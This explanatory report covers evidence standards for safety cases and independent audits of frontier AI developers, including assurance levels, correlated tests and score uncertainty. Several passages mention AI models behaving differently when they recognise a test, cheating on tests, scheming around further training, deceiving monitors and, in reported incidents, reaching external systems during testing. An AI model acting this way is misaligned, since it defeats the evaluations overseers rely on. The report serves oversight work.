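# Evidence standards for safety cases and audits of frontier AI developers

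## What are safety cases and audits of AI developers, and what is evidence for in them?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI systems with capabilities at or near the current best, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on broad capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. Its definition of a frontier developer includes companies that significantly extend someone else's frontier model, for instance by training it further, but excludes companies that only build products on top of one. Here, a model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus the software around it, including any safeguards.

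Developers publish claims that a system lacks some dangerous ability, that its safeguards work, or that staff follow the company's own rules. Outsiders cannot see most of the information needed to check these claims, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many of the details should stay confidential. Older industries have used safety cases and audits to deal with the same problem. In both, evidence gives people who did not build the system, and mostly cannot inspect it, grounds for believing or rejecting a claim about it.

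### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to get approval by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the whole system, and the safety case emerged as the alternative. Under this approach, the reviewer treats a system as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

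Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In their illustrative sketch, this is a less than one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope specifies the system, its users and its safeguards, and when the case lapses and the developer must write a new one. The argument breaks the objective down into smaller claims, and the evidence supports those claims.

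Evidence supports a safety claim only when an argument connects the two. Suppose testers send a chatbot 500 harmful requests and it answers five of them. That result shows how one version, behind one set of safeguards, handled those 500 requests. To conclude that the chatbot is safe to release, the developer must also claim that real users' requests resemble the 500, that the released version behaves like the tested one, and that one in a hundred is low enough. Each of these claims needs its own support. Critics in older fields say that an adequate argument of this kind is very hard to write and review, so safety cases can create false confidence. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

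### Audits

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far a set of criteria is fulfilled (reproduced in *Audit*, a glossary entry from ERA, the European Union's railway agency). The criteria can be published standards, legal requirements or the organisation's own policies, according to ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria and reports a conclusion.

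A developer writes a safety case to argue for a conclusion, but an auditor should not decide on a conclusion in advance. The PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, applies this principle to financial audits. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, defines audit evidence to include information that contradicts management's assertions as well as information that supports them.

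ISO's definition also covers an organisation's audits of itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that AI companies should conduct such audits because internal auditors can examine models, whole systems and governance, and continue to monitor these as they change. In the sections below, however, "audit" means an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information.

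An evaluation is a single test or measurement of a model or system. It may serve as evidence in a safety case or an audit, but it is neither. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual form, in which researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, for any activity that measures AI systems or the organisations running them. Assurance is the justified confidence that a review gives its readers. Its level depends largely on how much the reviewer checks and how much they take on trust.

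An auditor can check a developer's safety case. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. An auditor can also examine a company that has never written a safety case, by comparing its practices with its published safety policy, a law or a standard. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation, including systems that only the company's own staff use, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

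Such an audit can correctly find that a company follows its safety policy, but that finding is of limited use if the policy sets the danger threshold in the wrong place. Buhl and colleagues therefore want a safety case to also explain why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable.

### An example claim

One example is the claim that *the safeguards on this deployed system keep serious help with biological weapons below a stated rate*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released systems with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the systems would assist novices in weapons development. How much AI adds to the overall risk remains substantially uncertain, partly because studies of it are difficult to run.

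To be definite, the claim needs a grading scale for "serious help" and a denominator for "rate". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 0, for an answer that doesn't help at all, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the same model would give without safeguards. The choice of denominator can change the rate enormously. If a system handles ten million conversations a day, ten of them are serious attempts at misuse, and it helps in all ten, the developer could honestly report a rate of one in a million conversations or 100 per cent of attempts.

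Clymer and colleagues work through a similar case for a hypothetical developer. The developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate programs, called classifiers, to screen inputs and outputs. It also checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and pays for reports of ways around the safeguards. To test these safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team, meaning people with an incentive to defeat the safeguards, tries to get them answered. The developer plots the number of successes against the hours each person spent. An "uplift model" then uses those curves to estimate risk, defined as the expected harm with the system available minus the expected harm without it. The example claim covers only the help the system gives, so it needs no estimate of how many people would go on to cause harm.

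A developer defending the claim could draw on nine kinds of evidence. The examples are hypothetical.

| Kind of evidence | What the developer might offer | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The share of a fixed set of harmful requests that received serious help | The requests differ from those a real attacker would make |
| Red-team report | An account of how many hours testers needed to get past the safeguards | The testers had less skill, money or motivation than real attackers |
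| Logs | Monthly counts of requests that the classifiers blocked | Requests that slipped past the classifiers are missing from the count |
| Training and computing records | A record of the training runs that produced the deployed version | The record omits a later run that weakened the model's refusals |
| Internal documents | The written procedure for banning suspicious accounts | Staff do something different in practice |
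| Minutes | The record of the meeting that approved the release | The minutes give the decision and leave out the objections |
| Interviews | An engineer's description of how the team handles alerts | The company chose which engineer the auditor would meet |
| Written representation | A formal statement by an executive that no known way around the safeguards remains open | The executive is sincere and has not heard of one |
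| Incident reports | A list of failures since release, with the time each took to fix | The list contains only failures that somebody noticed |

The first two weaknesses correspond to sub-claims that Clymer and colleagues require the developer to defend. The developer must also show that the safeguards in the test were a cautious stand-in for the real ones, since some parts, such as account bans, are easier to test separately. It must also show that the model behaves in the test as it does in use, and there is some evidence that this shouldn't be taken for granted. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment by the nonprofit lab Transluce that kept the tasks the same but varied who the model appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for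 an AI company.

Statements by staff are weak evidence on their own. A written representation is a formal statement that company staff give an auditor as evidence. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2022), the Irish version of the international auditing standard on written representations, treats them as necessary but never sufficient by themselves. The PCAOB takes the same position on answers from company personnel. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors chiefly need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents gets no further than an auditor with none. These positions are compatible because an interview can show the auditor where to look, and the records can then show whether the interviewee was right.

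### What makes evidence adequate

Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it to support the conclusion, and appropriate if it is relevant to the conclusion and reliable. Both terms come from financial auditing, where auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is of better quality. The PCAOB adds that more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality, which applies directly to AI testing. If a test uses the wrong kind of harmful requests, adding ten thousand more of them does not strengthen the example claim.

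Relevance depends partly on which error the test can catch, because a procedure designed to find overstatement may miss understatement. For the example claim, the dangerous error is underestimating the rate. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for estimates that err towards overstating risk, and don't require them to be exact.

"Reliability" has two meanings. Auditors use it mainly for the trustworthiness of the source and of the route by which the evidence arrived. The PCAOB, for example, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from an internal one, evidence the auditor obtained directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and originals above copies. In measurement, the word means repeatability. Evidence can be reliable in one sense but not the other. An independent laboratory's test may give a different answer every week, while a developer's internal test may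 give the same answer every time without an outsider ever having witnessed it. Here, reliability means that a result is accurately produced and would come out much the same if somebody repeated the work. Doubts about the source come under verifiability.

Evidence is verifiable if someone other than the developer can check that it is genuine, complete and correctly reported. ISO's definition of audit evidence, as reproduced in ERA's *Audit evidence*, requires information to be relevant to the criteria "and verifiable". For the example claim, completeness is probably harder to check than genuineness, because an auditor with an authentic red-team report still needs to know whether there was a second one with worse results.

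Validity is whether a test measures what the claim is about. A result can be repeatable and easy to check but still lack validity. For example, a biology quiz may yield a steady score without measuring whether the safeguards stop a determined user. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to protect two forms of validity, construct validity (the test captures the intended concept) and ecological validity (the result holds under realistic conditions).

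Representativeness is whether what was examined represents everything the claim covers, including systems, users, settings and parts of the company. A developer that tests its chat product in English has tested only part of what is covered by a claim about a system that also works in other languages and inside other companies' software. Currency is whether the evidence still describes the current system and company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust models and users change their habits. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case keeps its red team working after release for this reason, and has to show that it could correct the deployment within about a month of seeing the risk rise. Clymer and colleagues describe the month as an arbitrary placeholder.

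### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. It followed a run of incidents in which AI models under test had reached external systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers the companies accepted: internal controls on model capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to receive the reports. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

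The accord has no penalties and no rule on who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. There was no agreed standard elsewhere either. Evaluators told NPR that there are no set rules for how they work with the companies or what their reports include, although several organisations have voluntarily adopted a list of minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues set out in January were a proposal. In November researchers were still asking how much access, data and compute audits need (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). The standards for financial auditing, the usual model, are also being revised. The IAASB, which writes the international auditing standards, has included a new definition of audit evidence for digital records in its *Proposed Revisions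 for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), and comments are due by 15 December.

The companies agreed to dates for the pledge on 3 December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have settled the standards for the controls being audited. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

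## How much evidence is enough?

The auditors that the accord's signatories are to hire will have to decide when they have enough evidence to write a conclusion. Financial auditors make that decision every year, under rules that list what they must consider but don't specify how much evidence is enough. Safety engineers have tried to go further and calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves.

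### Quantity and quality

The PCAOB rules out making up for poor evidence with more of the same type, but IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish version of the international standard on audit evidence, cautions only that more evidence may not be enough. Whether it helps depends on why the existing evidence is weak. If the people grading a chatbot's answers for serious help with biological weapons are careless, and mark some answers too high and others too low, their mistakes tend to cancel out over a larger number of answers. But if the graders know too little biology to recognise a dangerous answer, the auditor needs better graders before asking for more answers. Otherwise the graders will repeat the same mistake, and the auditor will only become more confident in a wrong figure.

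The amount of evidence needed also depends on what the auditor is trying to show. One interview may be enough to show that a safeguard was off for a week if an engineer admits it, but an engineer's insistence that it was never off proves very little. IAASA says more generally that questioning staff may uncover a misstatement but ordinarily cannot show that there is none. Missing evidence also counts, as when managers refuse to sign a statement that the auditor has asked for, and the refusal is itself audit evidence.

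Auditors finally decide how much evidence is enough by professional judgement, and they may weigh benefit against cost as one factor. The IAASB's proposed revision would make that judgement more demanding. According to the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter, auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, which they now only have to consider. They would also have to stand back after their main procedures and assess whether the evidence addresses the risks they identified, and they could not design their work to favour evidence that supports management. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text, which would apply to accounting periods starting about 18 months after approval. Anyone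 who draws on financial auditing for the accord will therefore be using the older rules.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor may also openly aim for less confidence. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance work other than financial audits and reviews, such as checks on sustainability reports or compliance with a law, so it is a closer model for AI audits than the financial standards. It defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to readers.

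For the example claim about biological weapons, an auditor giving reasonable assurance might state that, in their opinion, the safeguards kept the rate of serious help below the limit. An auditor giving limited assurance might state that nothing came to their attention to indicate a higher rate. That statement would be true even if the auditor had hardly looked, so ISAE 3000 requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the procedures behind it. The work must also raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Limited assurance covers every level from that minimum to just short of reasonable assurance, so readers can learn little from the label alone about how much assurance they are getting.

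Practitioners judge their results against the same materiality threshold in limited and reasonable assurance, so limited assurance does not tolerate larger errors, according to *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* by ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants. The smaller samples and narrower coverage of limited assurance make it more likely that an error above the threshold goes unnoticed.

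IAASB divides that chance into three parts. Inherent risk is how prone the claim is to error before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Auditors can directly influence only detection risk, so they must do more work when the other two are high. An auditor who starts in January under the accord has little reason to assume that control risk is low, because the companies will not yet have minimum standards for their internal controls.

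Neither level corresponds to a percentage, since ISAE 3000 describes the level of assurance as "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification". Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The standard also says that some errors would have such serious consequences that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to readers. A claim about whether a model could help someone make biological weapons is an obvious candidate.

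### Tests that share a blind spot

According to IAASA, consistent evidence from different sources, or of different kinds, ordinarily gives an auditor more assurance than the same items considered individually. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter.

If 200 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, a system picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe before any testing. If safe systems pass a test 95 per cent of the time and unsafe ones pass it 20 per cent of the time, then on average 760 safe systems and 40 unsafe ones will pass. A system that passes therefore has a 40 in 800, or 5 per cent, chance of being unsafe.

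These 800 systems then take a second test with the same pass rates. If the tests are independent, an unsafe system that passed the first is no more likely than any other unsafe system to pass the second. Only 8 of the 40 unsafe systems pass again, alongside 722 safe ones, and the chance that a remaining system is unsafe falls to 8 in 730, or about 1.1 per cent. But if 90 per cent of the unsafe systems that passed the first test also pass the second, 36 remain alongside the 722 safe ones, and the chance is about 4.7 per cent, barely lower than the 5 per cent after the first test.

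More tests of this kind would barely help. If 90 per cent of the remaining unsafe systems passed each time, it would take 29 such tests to match the single independent test, and by then almost four in five safe systems would have failed at least once. If every unsafe system that passed the first test also passed the second, a second pass would slightly raise the chance that a system is unsafe, to 5.2 per cent, because some safe systems would still fail.

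Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give the general rule. Let C be the claim that the system is safe, let E₁ and E₂ be the two passes, and read P(C | E₁) as the probability of C given E₁:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second pass raises confidence in the claim. The right side is the probability that a safe system passes the second test, divided by the probability that any system that passed the first test does. A safe system passes 95 per cent of the time in both versions of the example. Systems that passed the first test pass the second 91.25 per cent of the time if the tests are independent, and 94.75 per cent if they share the blind spot. The second pass therefore raises confidence that the system is safe from 95 per cent to 98.9 per cent if the tests are independent,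 but only to about 95.3 per cent if they share the blind spot, because the second pass was then almost certain anyway.

Two AI tests can miss the same problem because the same team wrote the requests for both, or because both used the same harness (the prompts, tools and control software through which the model works). The model may also recognise both as tests and behave better than usual. Hiring an outside laboratory removes one source of doubt, the developer's interest in the result, but the tests can still miss the same problem if the laboratory uses the developer's requests and harness.

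The reasoning does not depend on the exact figures in the example, but the resulting percentages do. If half the systems had been unsafe at the start, a system that passed once would still have had a 17 per cent chance of being unsafe. If the starting chance had stayed the same but unsafe systems had passed 60 per cent of the time, that figure would have been nearly 14 per cent. For a real frontier system, nobody knows either quantity well. To measure how often unsafe systems pass, testers would need a collection of systems that they know to be unsafe in the way they fear the real one might be. To set the starting chance, they would need a record of comparable releases. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster who has been wrong one time in 20. But forecasts can be checked every day, whereas a developer releases a few systems a year,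 each different from the last, and the harm in question may never have happened.

### Assurance 2.0

Two tests are very little evidence. Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, deals with the whole structure of a safety case, in which dozens of claims may depend on one another. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a template case about cyberattacks. The template uses an "inability" argument, which is meant to show that the AI system cannot do serious harm.

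The developer starts by making the argument logically sound. In one part of the hypothetical case, the developer claims that it will detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days of the attack. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the company shuts the system down within one day after that. These add up to seven days only if each step starts as soon as the last one ends. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to write down that assumption as a separate "side-claim", partly so that a reviewer can challenge it.

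The developer then weighs the evidence for the claims at the bottom. Confidence in a claim may be high because people already believed it, so Assurance 2.0 also measures how much the evidence changed that confidence. One measure subtracts the probability before the evidence from the probability after it. In the two-test example, the first pass adds 15 percentage points to confidence that the system is safe. An independent second pass adds 3.9 points, and a second pass from a test with the same blind spot adds about a quarter of a point. Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for how large the change must be, because that depends on what is at stake, and they leave the decision to the people using the method.

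The next step after this positive case is to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail. Suppose the evidence for a one-day shutdown is a successful drill. A reviewer could rebut the claim with evidence that the company once kept a dangerous system running for a week. The reviewer could undermine the evidence by showing that staff filled in the drill's timings afterwards. The reviewer could also accept that the drill was real but undercut the inference from it, because the company loses nothing by switching off a system in a drill. Barrett and colleagues raise a similar doubt, that staff may not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. Until the developer resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one, including the top-level claim.

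Developers are poorly placed to find these faults because they want the case to succeed. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose a courtroom-like division of labour, in which the developer's team argues for safety and challengers, first inside the company and then outside it, try to find flaws in the argument. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. One participant said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong inclination to confirm that the system was safe.

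Some doubts will remain, and the developer must assess the risk from each and openly accept it. In the cyber case, this becomes circular. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer relies on monitoring after release, which may miss some attacks. To accept that doubt, the developer has to estimate the harm from a missed attack, which is again of a kind nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues suspect that this problem applies to frontier AI generally. They tentatively propose arguing for resilience, the ability to withstand attacks that no one foresaw.

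### An objection from safety engineering

Assurance 2.0 tests whatever case a developer has written. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York criticize what has been going into those cases. They argue that alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have taken the name and prestige of safety cases from older industries but left out much of the method.

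Their main complaint is that these cases base the argument for release on final tests that found nothing wrong. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe to fly rests on decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as bird strikes are only one step in it. On this view, a safety case should cover an AI system from development until retirement. It might address whether the developer changed the training data to limit the model's knowledge of biological weapons, or whether managers considered the risks of an architecture whose reasoning is harder to read.

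They also find claims that rest directly on evidence, with no argument in between, such as the cyber template's claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues had already expanded that claim into several layers of sub-claims when they applied Assurance 2.0, so developers can fill this gap. A deeper problem is deciding which hazards count. Feakins and colleagues ask when a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard, and who decides, if a case covers only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of lives.

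The criticism applies to some cases more than others. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss steps throughout a system's life, and the safeguards case by Clymer and colleagues also extends beyond release. Its central point still applies to any case that relies mainly on tests before release, and the two-test calculation helps to explain why. Training records and design decisions can mislead, but for different reasons than a behavioural test. A model that recognises a test can change its answers, but it cannot change the record of its training data. Evidence from development may therefore add more than another round of testing.

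Feakins and colleagues also point to another way of deciding when to stop, the principle in British safety regulation that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The company responsible keeps reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This avoids a problem with multiplying probability by severity, which seems to give an intolerable score for any probability of human extinction above zero. In frontier AI, however, the company that judges what is practicable would also profit from release, which makes outside review of that judgement more important.

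Others doubt that safety cases are worth writing at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and others have objected that the British defence ministry's 1997 standards let a developer stop testing once it has one compelling case. The York group considers this a misreading, because the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and safety evaluation continues after release. The group accepts that a badly made case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. Greenblatt's objection probably applies most when developers write the case after they have finished the tests and set the launch date.

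### Should confidence be a number?

A number is attractive because developers could use it to decide when they have enough evidence. In some industries, standards serve this purpose indirectly by setting how much work each level of risk requires, as ISO 26262 does for cars and DO-178C does for aircraft software. Frontier AI had no equivalent when Barrett and colleagues wrote, so they tested whether Assurance 2.0's calculation could be used instead.

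They took the seven-day shutdown claim, which depends on seven judgements. Three are about how well the evidence supports the smaller claims, three about the side-claims attached to that evidence, and one about the side-claim that joins the steps. If the seven judgements are independent, the developer can multiply the confidence levels. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one. With illustrative values that included 60, 90 and 80 per cent for the three pieces of evidence, multiplication gave about 20 per cent confidence in the shutdown claim. The cautious method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

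For the whole fragment to reach 95 per cent, each of the seven judgements needs about 99.3 per cent under either method. A full safety case is much larger, and multiplying 100 independent judgements at 99.3 per cent each gives just under 50 per cent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could justify such high figures even for the fragment, particularly for a judgement about how executives will behave.

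Part of this pessimism comes from the method. Every extra claim lowers the result, so a developer who breaks an argument into small, well-supported steps may score worse than one who leaves the steps out. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a manual correction for this, but someone has to choose it. Multiplying also assumes the claims are independent, when the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown may all depend on the same budget and team, and so succeed or fail together. The method also can't credit two separate arguments for the same claim, which is where diverse evidence would help.

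Estimating the inputs is also difficult. Barrett and colleagues tried to do so using 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each playing one of 40 expert roles. Each instance gave its estimates, saw a summary of the group's answers and revised its own over up to five rounds. On 100 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's estimates were better calibrated than the site's own, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often events occurred. The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters in the cyber template were to hold. It put seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent, and the eighth, that a model might scheme its way around further training, at 19 per cent.

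When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, each figure varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. They present this as an advantage over human experts, who often disagree. But 50 copies of one model are an extreme case of tests that may share a blind spot. Their agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable, but they would agree just as closely if the model had a consistent misconception about scheming. The Metaculus result is better evidence, though performance on questions about public events may not carry over to questions about the inner workings of an AI company.

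Experience in other industries gives more reason for caution. Graydon and Holloway's review, as summarised by Barrett and colleagues, found that advocates of numerical methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing whether they worked, and that some methods produced implausible results. In an interview study of 19 practitioners, 13 viewed quantified confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method applies numbers only to arguments that have passed a check for soundness, and that it errs on the low side. But they attach little significance to the absolute values, and recommend using the numbers to compare versions of an argument, mainly for less critical systems.

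A very strict safety target makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer produces an argument that meets Buhl and colleagues' illustrative target of one in ten million per year, and is 95 per cent confident that the argument is right. If the argument is wrong, it gives no information about the risk. If the risk in that case were one in a thousand per year, the overall risk would be at least one in 20,000, or 500 times the target. Refining the one-in-ten-million figure would make no difference until the developer had reduced the doubt about the argument.

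That calculation is also a good argument for using numbers, because it shows where the risk comes from, which a phrase such as "high confidence" would hide. Numbers can also show which doubt to investigate first, and they make it harder for two reviewers to agree on a word while meaning different things by it. For frontier AI, they seem defensible for comparing arguments and finding weak points. But a developer that justified a release with "95 per cent confidence" would have to explain where each input came from, and at present those inputs would rest largely on judgement.

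### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade confidence on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) instead of calculating it. The levels describe how closely an auditor has looked and what the auditor could still have missed. At each higher level, auditors keep the access they had at the level below and gain more. Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates have "very high uncertainty".

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
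|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Queries to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off | Partial view of the models' internals, samples of training and test logs, computing records | Full access to all models, training data and detailed logs | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure |
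| Access to the company | Written representations, organisation chart, some key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal safety communications | Several separately chosen audit teams, short-notice inspections |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policy and documents | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
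| Cannot detect | Abilities that take great skill to draw out, any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sampled areas, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware supplies | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Computing records confirm that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on further training |
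| Rough cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as of January 2026 | Achievable, with early pilots done | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Possibly early 2027, with investment | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The example conclusion for this level is worded in the negative, as in a limited-assurance report, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not count such a brief engagement as an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the sampled areas represent the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. At AAL-3, the auditor assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues connect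 AAL-4 with arms-control verification and suggest that governments might need it to check compliance with a US-China agreement on AI safety.

To check the claim about biological weapons, an AAL-1 auditor might spend a few weeks trying to get serious help from the system and report the results. An AAL-2 auditor could rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, check that the tested model is the one in use, and notice if the developer had published only its best results. If the company had deliberately hidden a second version without safeguards, neither auditor would be likely to find it.

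Greater access does not remove every blind spot that auditors and developers share. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques as an uncertainty that remains even at AAL-3, because every developer and auditor may be relying on the same techniques. Their AAL-4 comes closest to addressing this, since it calls for several teams to verify the findings with "no shared dependencies".

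The levels rank audits but, unlike numerical confidence figures, do not indicate how much more likely a conclusion is to be true at AAL-2 than at AAL-1. A reader therefore cannot work out whether the extra several hundred thousand dollars was well spent. The levels' advantage is that an auditor can show fairly directly which records and staff were available, whereas nobody can show that confidence was 95 per cent rather than 85.

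Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might mean those whose systems came within three months of the best at some point in the previous year. The readiness dates were forecasts, and the one for AAL-2 depended on better ways to protect trade secrets and on standard methods. In January they still considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Since the White House accord does not fix the auditors' standards, a company could meet its December deadline by hiring an auditor for either a few weeks of testing or an inquiry lasting several years.

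## When can a test result be relied on?

After a few weeks of testing, an auditor has little evidence besides test scores. Error bars can show how much a score varies by chance, but they do not reveal consistent errors, such as those caused by the model cheating.

### How much scores vary

Suppose a model passes 140 of 200 tasks, or 70 per cent. If the tasks are independent examples of the work the claim covers, the standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200, or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 64 to 76 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

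The margin is wider when tasks are related. Suppose the 200 tasks are 50 questions in four versions each. If the model always passes or fails all four versions together, the developer has in effect run only 50 tasks, and the margin is about 13 points. If results for versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the overall score is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times what it would be for 200 independent tasks, and the margin is about 10 points.

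Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools), therefore runs each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

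Repeating a test reduces only the uncertainty from the third of tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. If the agent passed those tasks half the time, a single run of a 200-task test with this mix would have a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points. Running each task six times would reduce the margin to 5.9 points, and no number of repeats would bring it below 5.7. A developer that reports 1,200 runs, six on each of 200 tasks, therefore has far fewer than 1,200 independent results and would need new tasks to reduce the margin much further.

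The usual formula for the margin of error fails when the outcome is rare. If a system gives serious help with none of 300 harmful requests, the formula gives a margin of zero. But a system that helps 1 per cent of the time would also show no failures in 300 independent requests about one time in 20, so the result rules out only rates above about 1 per cent. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 requests without a failure, all of the kind that real attackers would make.

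Grading errors can make a test result wrong, and the grader is now often another model. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for how robots behave around people, shows two ways developers can check a model grader. When its grader scored 273 episodes a second time, every outcome stayed the same. But the grader agreed with the majority of three human graders on only about 90 per cent of sampled items.

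The human graders agreed with one another no better than that, and human grading is an uncertain standard in general. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a finding that differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results in a British medical exam. It also cites a computing education study in which 28 graders using the same marking guide showed almost no agreement.

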